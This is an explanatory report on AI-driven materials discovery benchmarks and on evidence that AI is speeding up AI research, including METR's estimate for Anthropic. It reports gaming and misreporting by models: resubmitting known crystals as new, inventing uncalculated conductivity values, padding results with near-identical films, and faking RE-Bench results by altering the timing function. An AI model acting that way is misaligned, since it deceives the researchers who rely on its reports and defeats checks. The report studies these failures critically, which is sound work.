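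Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench* reports that the models found more than 500 new materials by computer. Only one came with a recipe that the benchmark's grader considered worth trying.

### The task

AI chips use most of their energy moving data between memory and logic. Stacking the two would shorten the distance, and the company expects this to cut the energy used per bit by a factor of 10 to 100. But the insulating layers in a chip conduct heat poorly, so a stack traps heat.

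A modern AI chip gives off about 140 watts of heat per square centimetre, according to the company's launch announcement, Discovered Materials (2026). By a rough calculation, the temperature drops by 10 °C when that heat crosses 10 micrometres of silicon dioxide, the usual insulator, which conducts about 1.4 watts per metre per kelvin (W/(m·K)). Across the same thickness of a material that conducts 20 W/(m·K), the drop is 0.7 °C. These drops add up when heat has to cross many layers.

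A submission has to meet all of these requirements:

| Property | Requirement | For comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Thermal conductivity | Above 20 W/(m·K) | Silicon dioxide: about 1.4 |
| Dielectric constant | Below 10 | Silicon dioxide: about 4 |
| Young's modulus | At least 20 GPa | Window glass: about 70 |
| Shear modulus | At least 6 GPa | Window glass: about 30 |
| Dynamic stability | Atoms return to their places after a small push | Diamond passes |

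The dielectric constant matters because a chip must charge the insulation around a wire each time the wire's voltage changes, and the energy this takes is proportional to the constant. A limit of 10 is generous, since a material with that constant would take about two and a half times as much energy to charge as silicon dioxide. The stiffness limits exclude only soft solids.

Diamond and aluminium nitride already meet every requirement in the table, but chipmakers don't use them everywhere because it is hard to grow good films of them at temperatures a finished circuit can survive, roughly 400 °C. The difficult part in practice is making the film, which the table doesn't test.

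Dynamic stability is also a weaker condition than lying on the hull: diamond is dynamically stable but lies above the hull. The listed requirements set no limit on energy above the hull, which GNoME and the A-Lab both used to choose candidates. Omitting this limit is defensible for films, because some deposition methods can make crystals that are not the most stable. But it also lets a model propose crystals that are unlikely to form.

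Each run used between 30 and 100 million tokens (a token is a piece of text, on average somewhat less than a word). One run had 638 messages, or at least 47,000 tokens per message, so the totals probably include earlier text that the model processes again at every step.

### Many materials, one recipe

The published breakdown of recipe grades covers four of the seven models. The grader gave each recipe one of three grades: a reviewer would not attempt it because of a critical flaw, a reviewer could attempt it but it would probably fail, or a reviewer would attempt it.

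| Model | Computed materials per run | Critically flawed | Unlikely to succeed | Plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 81% (65 of 80) | 18% (14) | 1% (1) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 96% | 4% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.0 | – | – | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.8 | – | – | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 100% (43 of 43) | 0% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 88% | 12% | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | – | – | 0 |

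(The table gives only percentages for Opus 5 and Fable 5 because their published counts add up to slightly more than the stated totals.)

The most common flaw was that the recipe was not a reasonable way to form the intended crystal. Depositing a film means choosing a method, starting chemicals, equipment and conditions so that the intended crystal grows and competing crystals don't. A mistake in any of these choices can ruin the film. Some recipes, especially those from Opus 5 and Kimi K3, would have been dangerous to try.

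GPT-5.6 Sol's single plausible recipe is weak evidence that it is the best model at this task. Sol wrote 80 of the roughly 500 graded recipes, so if every recipe had the same tiny chance of being plausible, the only plausible one would have come from Sol about 16% of the time. The shares of flawed recipes are more informative. Sol's 81% is clearly better than Opus 5's 96%, but its lead over Fable 5 could be due to chance, particularly since one run can produce many similar recipes.

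A model may write a flawed recipe because it knows too little about deposition, or because it chose a crystal for which nobody could write a good recipe. The computed score encourages the second mistake because it rewards a crystal's properties and doesn't account for how hard the crystal is to make. A specialist would probably look for improvements among films that existing equipment can grow. Asking the models for recipes for films that laboratories already make would test their knowledge of deposition separately from their choice of crystal.

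The result also needs a human comparison. The first recipe for a compound nobody has made usually fails, whoever writes it. Most of the A-Lab's recipes failed too, although its team had chosen targets that were easy to handle. Specialists could write recipes for some of the same 500 crystals and submit them to the same grader without revealing who wrote them. If the specialists did much better, the models would be lacking knowledge that better models might have.

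### What the 500 counts

The company calls the materials "previously unknown", but its test required only that there be no record of anyone depositing the material as a thin film under the specified manufacturing conditions (EconoTimes, *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August*, 2026). A compound that chemists have made as a powder for decades could pass. That definition is reasonable for a chipmaker, who needs a film, but it adds a fourth meaning of "new" to the three that already cause confusion in this field.

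The figure of "over 500" is also uncertain. The stated totals for the four models in the breakdown add up to about 505, which seems to be where that figure comes from. At the leaderboard's rates, Sol would have needed 20 runs to find its 80 materials, and Fable 5 would have needed 94 to find its 160. It is more likely that the total includes submissions that failed some requirements, or runs that the leaderboard leaves out, than that the company ran Fable 5 nearly five times as often as Sol. Either way, the total is not a reliable count of materials that met every requirement in a fair comparison.

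Some of the models also submitted material they had already found as new, and reported properties they had not calculated. The company found most of this in Anthropic's Claude models. It calls this reward hacking, which means raising a score by exploiting how the scoring works instead of doing the task. In one earlier run, 58 submissions described the same crystal. The novelty check missed this because it compared unit cells, and the same crystal can be described with a larger repeating block. Standard crystallography software reduces these descriptions to their smallest form almost instantly, so this fault is easy to fix, like the exact duplicates in GNoME's list.

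Materials that really are different, but only slightly, are a harder case. One model worked through a series of diamond films with hydrogen on their surfaces, C₂H, C₃H, C₄H and so on, each one layer of carbon thicker than the last. Their dielectric constants rise slowly from 4.5 towards diamond's 5.7, and their thermal conductivities are all around 650 to 680 W/(m·K) in the model's own table. Each film has its own formula, so each can count as a discovery, and the series can continue indefinitely. Physicists had proposed the first member long before. MatterGen had the same problem, because its novelty check treated different proportions of one known mixture as different materials.

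The unmeasured values are a different problem. The instructions asked for measured conductivities, meaning values calculated with the simulation tools, and told the models that the grader would recompute them. One model nevertheless made 15 submissions in a row with an invented value. Recomputing protects the benchmark's score, but a researcher who has only the model's report must check the numbers as well as the conclusion, which uses up some of the time the model saved. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark built from academic and industrial materials research, found a related weakness in the seven models it tested, which chose outcomes that the evidence did not support.

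According to Discovered Materials, OpenAI's models exploited the scoring less but became "agitated/fatigued/confused" during long runs. Those words describe the models' text and give little evidence about its cause. A count of discoveries depends on the checks behind it at least as much as on the model, and a stronger model may find more ways around a weak check. Counts from before and after a change to the checker can't be compared.

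Even an honest calculation may overstate how well the film would conduct heat, because simulations normally assume a perfect crystal. Vibrations carry the heat in an insulator, and its conductivity is roughly a third of the product of its heat capacity, the vibrations' speed and the distance they travel before scattering. If vibrations travel 50 nanometres in a perfect crystal with a conductivity of 200 W/(m·K), a film whose tiny grains scatter them after 5 nanometres would have a conductivity of only 20, the benchmark's limit.

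### Can a language model grade recipes?

Specialists in thin-film deposition, from PhD-level researchers to professors, wrote the rubrics for judging recipes. A language model graded each recipe against the rubric, and the specialists reviewed and calibrated its grades. Grading by hand would have taken far longer, and each experiment to test a recipe takes hours and often costs hundreds of dollars.

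Earlier work gives some support for this approach. *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery* (2025) introduced AlchemyBench, a test based on 17,000 expert-verified published recipes, and reported that a language-model judge agreed strongly with experts. But the experts may be wrong too, and a judge using a rubric based on what usually works could reject an unusual route that would succeed.

The stricter test is to compare the grades with laboratory results, and *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (2026) has a design that would suit it. Its chemists tried eight oxides under the same 30 sets of conditions, 240 syntheses in all, and measured the purity of each product. Three of the oxides had no published synthesis, while others, including a lithium conductor, are well known. Comparing the two groups shows whether a judge understands the chemistry or remembers the literature,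 because it can't remember a synthesis that nobody has published. The chemists kept seven of the eight names secret so that later models can't learn them. They also left one oxide out of the comparison because X-ray diffraction could not reliably distinguish its new ordered form from its well-known disordered one.

So far, Discovered Materials is trying to make only the candidate with the plausible recipe. This can show whether the grader was too generous in that case, but not whether it was too harsh in the other 500. About 40 recipes were graded in the middle category, meaning a reviewer could attempt them but would expect them to fail. If the company tried all of them and two worked, the benchmark's reported count of one makeable material would be too low, and the company would know how far to trust its grader. Trying a random sample of the recipes graded as critically flawed, excluding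 the dangerous ones, would be an even better test.

### The company's interest and what has happened since

Discovered Materials has a commercial interest in showing that AI agents can find chip materials quickly, and it announced the benchmark on the same day as a $9 million investment led by Lightspeed India Partners. The press release mentions "hundreds of new materials discovered by frontier AI models" but omits the recipe result. The benchmark's page displays that result prominently, which a company trying only to impress investors would probably not have done. However, a poor score for general-purpose models may also help a firm that offers its own agents, experts and laboratory. The company's interest could bias the results in either direction, and the best safeguard would be for outsiders to rerun the models and grade the recipes.

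As of 20 October 2026, the company had not announced that the attempted synthesis had succeeded or given a date for its next milestone, EconoTimes reported. It has also said that it made thermal-interface materials, which carry heat from a chip to its cooler, that match existing products. But it has not identified them as candidates from the benchmark, so they don't show that the models' proposals work. In November the founders announced $1 million in prizes for solving five longstanding problems in materials science, according to Hindustan Times' *IIT Madras alumni-founded AI startup offers up to $1 million* (2026).

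Even if the one recipe worked, someone would still have to show that the film is the predicted crystal, which the A-Lab and MatterGen cases suggest is easy to get wrong, and then measure its conductivity. The company says that moving a new material from an experiment to a chip factory takes years and hundreds of millions of dollars, which limits how soon better materials could give AI developers better chips.

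The August leaderboard is already out of date. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.1 by 2 September, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was available later that month. Ruby on Rails (2026), the project behind a popular website-building tool, ran 17 models on 21 programming tasks, three times each. Fable 5.1 solved 92% of the runs, against 90% for Fable 5, at about half the cost. But programming scores are a poor guide to scores on the materials benchmark. Fable 5 was near the top of the programming test and sixth of seven in the materials search, while Sonnet 5 was last of the seven in programming and third in materials. The correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. Seven models are too few to establish that the two skills are unrelated, but the weak correlation gives little support for predicting progress in one from progress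 in the other.

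## How far AI already speeds up AI research

The evidence that AI speeds up research is stronger for AI development than for materials science. By the best available estimate, Anthropic improved its models about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the previous year and a half, and AI probably caused much of the speedup.

### The research cycle in AI development

A researcher thinks of a change to a model's architecture, its training data or the way training adjusts its parameters. The researcher, or increasingly an AI agent, writes the code. A training run produces the changed model, and a program scores it, for example by measuring how well it predicts text that was not in its training data. The researcher compares the score with the unchanged model's and decides what to try next.

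A public contest called the NanoGPT speedrun is a small version of this cycle. Entrants try to train a small language model to a fixed error level as quickly as possible on eight chips. Each attempt takes minutes, and the training time is the score. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, tested Claude Mythos 5.2 on a variant of the task before the model's release. Largely because of the model's result on this test, METR (2026) judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

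| Step | Materials research | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | A composition and structure | A change to the architecture, data or training method |
| Preparation | Choose a recipe, weigh and mix powders | Write code |
| Run | Heat the sample, often for most of a day | Train a model, for minutes or for months |
| Score | X-ray diffraction, then a property measurement | A program computes the error or the share of problems solved |
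| Interpretation | Which crystals are in the powder, and are they new? | Is the gain real, and will it hold in a larger model? |
| Scarcest input | Furnace time and expert analysis | Chips |

An agent can do everything in the right-hand column from a computer. Each attempt is also better recorded, because the code, data and settings of a failed training run describe exactly what failed, whereas a failed synthesis may have depended on how somebody ground the powder.

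Chips are the main constraint. A leading company's largest training run occupies tens of thousands of them for weeks or months, so researchers test ideas on small models first. Small models' scores are still noisy, because training starts from random values. Suppose the final error varies by about 1% between otherwise identical runs, and an idea would lower it by 0.5%. Averaging n runs with the idea and n without leaves an uncertainty of 1% × √(2/n) in the difference. The gain can be told from noise only when this falls to about 0.25%, which takes 32 runs with the idea and 32 without. A company can train a small model 64 times but not its largest one, so somebody has to judge which changes to trust at full scale.

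Some changes may not carry over from small experiments to larger training runs at all. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, which studies the transition to advanced AI, says some better algorithms may emerge only at new scales. If so, progress would slow whenever training runs stopped growing, however many small experiments AI could run (Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*).

### AlphaEvolve's improvements to Gemini

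Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is a well-documented case of AI improving an AI system. A person supplies a working program and a second program that scores it. Gemini models propose edits, the scoring program runs each edited version, and the best versions become the starting points for further edits.

AlphaEvolve found a faster way for Google's chips to split up the large matrix multiplications involved in training Gemini. This sped up that piece of code by 23% and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve also wrote a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the computing capacity in Google's data centres, and it sped up another piece of code used in AI models by up to 32.5%.

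In the first result, Gemini models helped to train Gemini models faster, but the gain was small. Code that runs 23% faster takes about 19% less time, so a 1% cut in total training time implies that this code accounted for only about 5% of the total. Even if AlphaEvolve had made the code infinitely fast, it would have saved about 5%. To save more, it would need to improve other parts of the process that a program can score as easily. People chose the targets and wrote the scoring programs.

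### Trials with developers

Several of the company's figures for AlphaEvolve measure code, but it is harder to measure how much AI tools speed up the people who use them. In early 2025 METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each of 246 tasks whether they could use AI. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the programmers thought it had made them faster.

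METR repeated the trial with newer tools and reported the results in *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Programmers from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, but both estimates were consistent with no effect. The design had also become unreliable, since 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, and those were presumably the tasks where it helped most.

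A pilot later in the year avoided this problem by giving everyone AI and the same task. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The speed-up over working without AI should be larger, provided that Opus 4.6 helped at all. However, the pilot tested only one task, scored by a single number, and AI tends to do best on tasks of that kind.

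### METR's estimate for Anthropic

A company's overall rate of progress depends on much more than the time its staff spend on tasks. To measure that rate, METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

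The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Since October 2025 it has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but METR's staff would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

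The estimate depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace. Including Anthropic's unreleased models rules out that reading. Adding models from other developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understate its models, or because the company tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR's estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 across all the analyses it tried. All are above 1, but some are so close to 1 that the benchmark data alone do not establish a doubling.

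According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information and redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes intermediate measures of progress, estimates of how fast algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR reports no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers have to take this on trust.

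There are some reasons to trust METR's estimate. Anthropic did not pay METR, although it supplied free tokens, and the estimate contradicted what the company had told the public in August. METR also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. However, METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises the redactions. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its chips between capabilities and safety work.

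AI can speed up AI research without automating it. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR also thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. The research group Epoch AI reached the same conclusion with a test called InnovationEval, and *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen, 2026) has "No" as its headline finding.

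### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic's rate of progress has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without it Anthropic would be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR calls this judgment substantially uncertain and thinks other factors contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

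Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what this would mean for the researchers. Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Progress comes from more training compute and better algorithms, and because the two multiply each other, their growth rates add. If each supplied half of the old growth and compute keeps growing as before, total growth can double only if algorithms improve three times as fast (0.5 + 1.5 = 2). If compute supplied a third, algorithms must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

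Better algorithms require both researchers' labour and chips for testing their ideas. If the two matter equally, the pace of improvement rises only with the square root of labour, so going two to three times as fast takes four to nine times as much labour. Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Cotra therefore estimates a labour gain of about ten times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally report.

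That agreement is weak support, because the 2025 trial showed that people are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in its February risk report, citing the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty of getting calibrated answers. The calculation also assumes that chips for experiments did not become more plentiful.

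Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, disputes this assumption. A company whose researchers produce far more ideas has a strong reason to give them more chips, and counting those chips brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. Tadepalli models progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Doubling progress through labour alone would take 3.5 times as much labour. If compute doubled too, doubling labour would be enough, and labour would explain only 55% of the growth. Multiplying METR's 80% by that 55% puts AI's share at about 44%.

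It is not yet clear whether Anthropic did this. Davidson assumes that compute growth has not accelerated, and concludes that a near-doubling from labour alone rules out the strongest claims that chips hold research back, although they could still do so later. METR's published finding covers training compute, which may not show how many chips went to experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* has since proposed publishing how the company allocates compute and how much of its AI research AI performs. The acceleration is better established than its cause, and a breakdown of compute that went back to 2024 and separated experiments from final training runs would largely resolve the dispute over the cause.

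### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this kind of acceleration. According to Cotra's summary of the July 2026 version, the threshold is met if the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if AI, rather than more chips or other inputs, is plausibly the cause.

In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), a private version that METR read gave a central estimate just below two and said the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July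 models posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Anthropic, which was by then preparing to sell shares to the public, said in a securities filing in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said that it had. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Because the policy counts expected as well as observed acceleration, the announcement is partly a forecast. It doesn't independently confirm METR's measurement, although Anthropic has seen the evidence that it kept out of METR's text.

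### Mathematics and the built-in referee

AI advanced even faster in mathematics during 2026. On 8 September OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow and are the subject of a million-dollar prize problem. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*. In October the company released 722 mathematical manuscripts. An unreleased model used about as much computing on each one as three hours of ChatGPT's most intensive mode, according to 机器之心.

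On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). By contrast, correcting the A-Lab's count of 41 compounds took 26 months.

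Liam Fedus, co-founder of Periodic Labs, attributes such differences to the fact that mathematics has its own way to check answers, as 机器之心 summarizes his view. A model trained on people's preferences between two answers learns style and intent, but those preferences are a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. Programming agents improved quickly once training could reward them for code that passed tests, and Lean makes the same kind of reward possible for proofs. No formal system can establish whether an alloy will crack when hot. Fedus argues that even a system that had absorbed all human knowledge could only narrow down the hypotheses and would then need an experiment.

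Fedus has a commercial reason to say so, since his company builds laboratories, but the argument fits the cases well. One qualification is that materials science does have an automatic check for part of the cycle. DFT scored every candidate that GNoME sent to it, and the networks improved from those scores. But DFT calculated the energy of an ordered crystal at absolute zero, while chemists wanted to know what would form in a furnace, so the scores were useful only as far as they helped answer that question.

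Checking a proof in Lean comes close to that ideal. If the formal statement matches the conjecture, a proof that passes is correct, and checking it takes far less work than finding it. People still have to check that the statement matches and decide which theorems are worth proving. Only some of the 722 manuscripts came with Lean proofs, and mathematicians have to read the others.

AI research falls between the two. A program can score a small training run in minutes, but testing a change to the largest models requires a large training run. Benchmarks also measure only some of what people want from a model, and models can learn to exploit the scoring, as some did when they submitted invented conductivities to Discovered Materials. METR's estimate has the same limit, since AECI consists of tasks with clear answers and Anthropic's models are close to the maximum on a growing number of its benchmarks.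 *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that it is unclear how well the findings apply to more complex work. The doubling was therefore measured where automatic checking works best, and progress may have been slower on work that only an expert can judge.

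## What the cases have in common and where they differ

AI research has sped up most clearly where a program can check the result. The materials projects mostly ran into trouble where a program could not check their results, or where nobody ran the check. The table lists the projects roughly in order of publication. A compound counts as new to science if nobody had reported it before or, for the superconductors, if nobody had reported that it superconducts.

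| Case | Claim | Candidates | Made, or usable recipe | Shown new to science | What failed | Who found it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNoME (2023) | 381,000 stable crystals | 381,000 | 736 match crystals that others made | None by DeepMind | Disorder, novelty | Outside chemists, 4 months |
| A-Lab (2023) | 41 novel compounds | 58 targets | 36 of 57 | A handful at most, all disputed | Identification, novelty | Outside chemists, within weeks; corrected after 26 months |
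| Toner-Rodgers (2024, disowned) | 44% more discoveries with AI | No reliable data | No reliable data | None | The data | A computer scientist, 2 months; MIT disowned it after 6 |
| MatterGen (2025) | A new material with a requested stiffness | 32,768 generated, 4 tried | 1 | None undisputed | Novelty check | An outside chemist, 10 months |
| SuperC (2025) | 2 new superconductors | A family of kagome compounds | 2 | 2 | Predicted temperatures too high | The team, same paper |
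| Berkeley glovebox laboratory (2026) | Agents improve lithium conductors | 263 samples designed by agents | Few met the target | Probably some mixtures | Removing an impurity | The team, same paper |
| ElementsClaw (2026) | 4 new superconductors | 68,000 | 6 of 8 superconducted | Up to 6, all close to known ones | One prediction wrong, temperatures too high | The team, same paper |
| SynAgent (2026) | An agent finds good growth conditions | 18 runs | A known material | Not attempted | Early predictions | The agent, during the runs |
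| Material Discovery Bench (2026) | Over 500 unknown materials | Over 500 | 1 plausible recipe, none made by October | Not tested | Recipes | The company, at release |

Outsiders found the main fault in the first four cases, and the teams reported it themselves in the other five. Teams have probably become more careful, but critics have also had less time to examine the newer projects. Juelsholt took ten months to present his reanalysis of MatterGen's sample, and the ElementsClaw paper is eight months old. Nobody has yet published an independent check of whether its hafnium and zirconium compounds are distinct materials.

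### Proposing compounds outpaced making them

The ElementsClaw project screened 2.4 million crystals but made only eight compositions. Khan (2026) writes in *How AI and Automation Are Changing Materials Discovery* that "proposing plausible compounds is now cheap but making them is not". The A-Lab made 36 of its targets in 17 days. At that rate, one laboratory would need about 490 years to make GNoME's 381,000 crystals, even if they were as easy to make as the A-Lab's targets, most of which chemists had already reported in some form.

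Some laboratory work goes faster. Khan describes a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool that ran 688 experiments in eight days, or 86 a day, compared with the A-Lab's 21. But the robot was improving a single photocatalyst mixture and did not have to make and identify a different crystal each time.

Nobody needs all 381,000 crystals, so it may matter more whether software can pick out the ones that chemists can make. *A Synthesizability-Guided Pipeline for Materials Discovery* (Prein, O'Leary and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt to do this by a team based mostly at the Paris company Altrove. The team took structures thought never to have been made from the Materials Project, GNoME and Alexandria, and scored how likely a laboratory was to succeed in making each one. Several hundred scored highly. The team tried 16 targets and made seven in three days. With so few targets, the true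 success rate could be anywhere from 20% to 70%, but this kind of result is more useful than another long list. The work also exposed gaps in the records of which compounds chemists have already made.

### The experiments mostly worked, but the evidence did not support the claims

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates three things that an automated laboratory has to get right, and a laboratory can do well on one and badly on another. The machines must carry out the experiment that the software specified, the result must improve the choice of the next experiment, and the record must support the final claim.

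The A-Lab did well on the first two. Its robots mostly followed the recipes, and its search algorithm learned from failures. It fell short on the third because the diffraction patterns did not establish that it had made 41 novel compounds. MatterGen's test also fell short on the third, although people did the synthesis. Xu and colleagues add that a system can raise its throughput without improving its evidence, and that a robot following a fixed script can produce very solid evidence if its measurements are good. A laboratory's degree of autonomy is therefore a poor guide to whether its discoveries are real.

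### Novelty checks failed in similar ways

Software wrongly classified materials as new in four of the cases. The usual reason for GNoME, the A-Lab and MatterGen was disorder. In Material Discovery Bench, it happened because a crystal was described with a larger repeating block.

*Computed materials proposals depart from the structural memory of experimental discovery* (2026) compares 5,000 GNoME entries with more than 81,000 formulas recorded in the ICSD since 1980. Only 3.6% of the entries use a set of elements that occurs in any of those formulas, but 76.8% have a familiar ratio of atoms, such as one to one to one. An entry's novelty therefore usually lies in its combination of elements. A program that compares formulas will count such an entry as new even when two of its metals are interchangeable, as in DyHo₂Rh₉. The 5,000 entries are a curated selection, so the full list may be less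 novel than these figures suggest.

A different kind of program could have warned the A-Lab team that some of its compounds might not be new. *Geographic-style maps with a local novelty distance* describes a search that compares crystals by geometry and ignores their elements. Within a few seconds, it found a close geometric match in the ICSD for each of the 43 compounds the A-Lab reported, and two of the 43 were already in the database with the same composition. For Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, which the team later withdrew, the closest match was ZnCr₂O₄. The withdrawn compound has iron in place of some of the chromium. Similar geometry does not prove that a compound is known, but a chemist could have checked all 43 pairs in an afternoon.

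### Claims shrank where people made samples

Several recent projects have claimed much less than those of 2023. Microsoft's *Advancing AI for materials with MatterSim* reports that the company's software picked out a form of tantalum phosphide as a good conductor of heat. Collaborators at two universities made it and measured a thermal conductivity of 152 W/(m·K), close to that of silicon. Microsoft states that others had made the compound before and claims only that nobody had considered it as a heat conductor. *Guided Diffusion for the Discovery of New Superconductors* (2025) reports 28 distinct stable structures among 773 crystals, and warns that some predicted compounds may form as disordered mixtures or may look new only because the databases are incomplete.

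Projects whose main result is a list of candidate materials have changed less. Li and colleagues, for example, write that their 68,000 candidates expand the known range of superconductors "by orders of magnitude". Teams that make samples have to deal with impurities and wrong predictions, which they can avoid if they only produce a list on a computer.

### Timing

Materials research would be a leading indicator for AI research only if its automation came first. The GNoME and A-Lab papers both appeared on 29 November 2023. In May 2025, Google DeepMind announced that AlphaEvolve had improved Gemini's training, and Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025. By those dates, materials research was ahead of AI research by a year and a half to two years.

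This comparison uses announcements for one field and measured results for the other. If announcements count, software came first, because GitHub has sold Copilot, its AI programming assistant, since 2022. If only results that held up count, the two fields progressed at about the same time. Language-model agents began designing samples in the Berkeley glovebox in November 2025, weeks after the start of the period in which METR found the speed-up at Anthropic, and other groups confirmed in December 2025 that YRu₃B₂ superconducts. Either way, materials had no clear lead. Even if materials had led by two years, that would be one observation, and a forecaster would need several to know whether the gap is usually two years or two months.

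### Shared cause

GNoME's networks improved with more data, as language models do. Merchant and colleagues report that the networks also made accurate predictions for crystals with five or more elements, despite training only on crystals with up to four. Larger models trained on more data can thus handle cases beyond their training, which helps language models too. But this could be true in any field with plenty of data and an easy way to score predictions. GNoME and MatterGen can't write code, read papers or plan an experiment, so their progress is weak evidence of when an AI system will be able to do AI research.

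The link is much closer for the agents. GPT-5 chose experiments in the Berkeley glovebox, and the models in Material Discovery Bench also write software. In *Towards Agentic Intelligence for Materials Science*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a general shift in the field from specialised networks towards such agents. They argue that weak models hold back autonomous discovery less than the lack of a system that connects the separate tools to experimental results. If they are right, a much better language model might speed up AI research within weeks but barely change materials results until laboratories were ready to use it.

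The Michigan Institute for Computational Discovery and Engineering's *The Scientific Challenge Atlas* offers a way to predict which fields will respond to automation first. It divides scientific problems into those that need only reasoning, those that need a computer search using a trusted model, and those that need new measurements. It lists only the first two kinds, because AI could solve them without waiting for experiments. Much of AI research is a computer search of the second kind, except for changes that only a full training run can test. The atlas puts a problem in the measurement group when the model used for the search isn't trustworthy enough. GNoME also searched by computer, but DFT doesn't handle disorder reliably, so deciding which of GNoME's crystals are real belongs in the measurement group.

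The clearest effect of the shared cause so far is that models in both settings have raised their scores without doing the work. Zhang and colleagues cite METR's RE-Bench, a test of AI research tasks, in which models faked a good result by altering the function that measures time. Both Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 made the repeated submissions in Material Discovery Bench, and Discovered Materials quotes Fable 5 justifying its series of diamond films by saying that each new composition would add another candidate scoring about 0.74. Materials benchmarks can therefore give some warning of how models will behave in AI research, even if they are little help in predicting how fast that research will go.

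### Reliability

A forecaster who accepted the 2023 claims when they appeared would have expected the A-Lab and a few imitators to have produced thousands of novel compounds by now, since 41 in 17 days is about 880 a year from one laboratory. The forecaster would also have believed that an AI system could choose, run and interpret its own experiments and succeed 71% of the time. From this, the forecaster would naturally have inferred that AI systems could soon do the same in AI research, perhaps by 2025, because experiments there are easier to run.

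Both predictions would have been wrong. The A-Lab's corrected results contain at most a handful of new compounds. In early 2025, AI tools slowed down the programmers in METR's trial, and AI research had not been fully automated by late 2026.

A forecaster who instead took the 2024 critiques as a sign that AI was overrated in research generally would also have been wrong, this time by expecting too little. While the A-Lab team was preparing its correction, Anthropic's progress was speeding up, and later in 2026 AI systems proved some of the best-known conjectures in mathematics.

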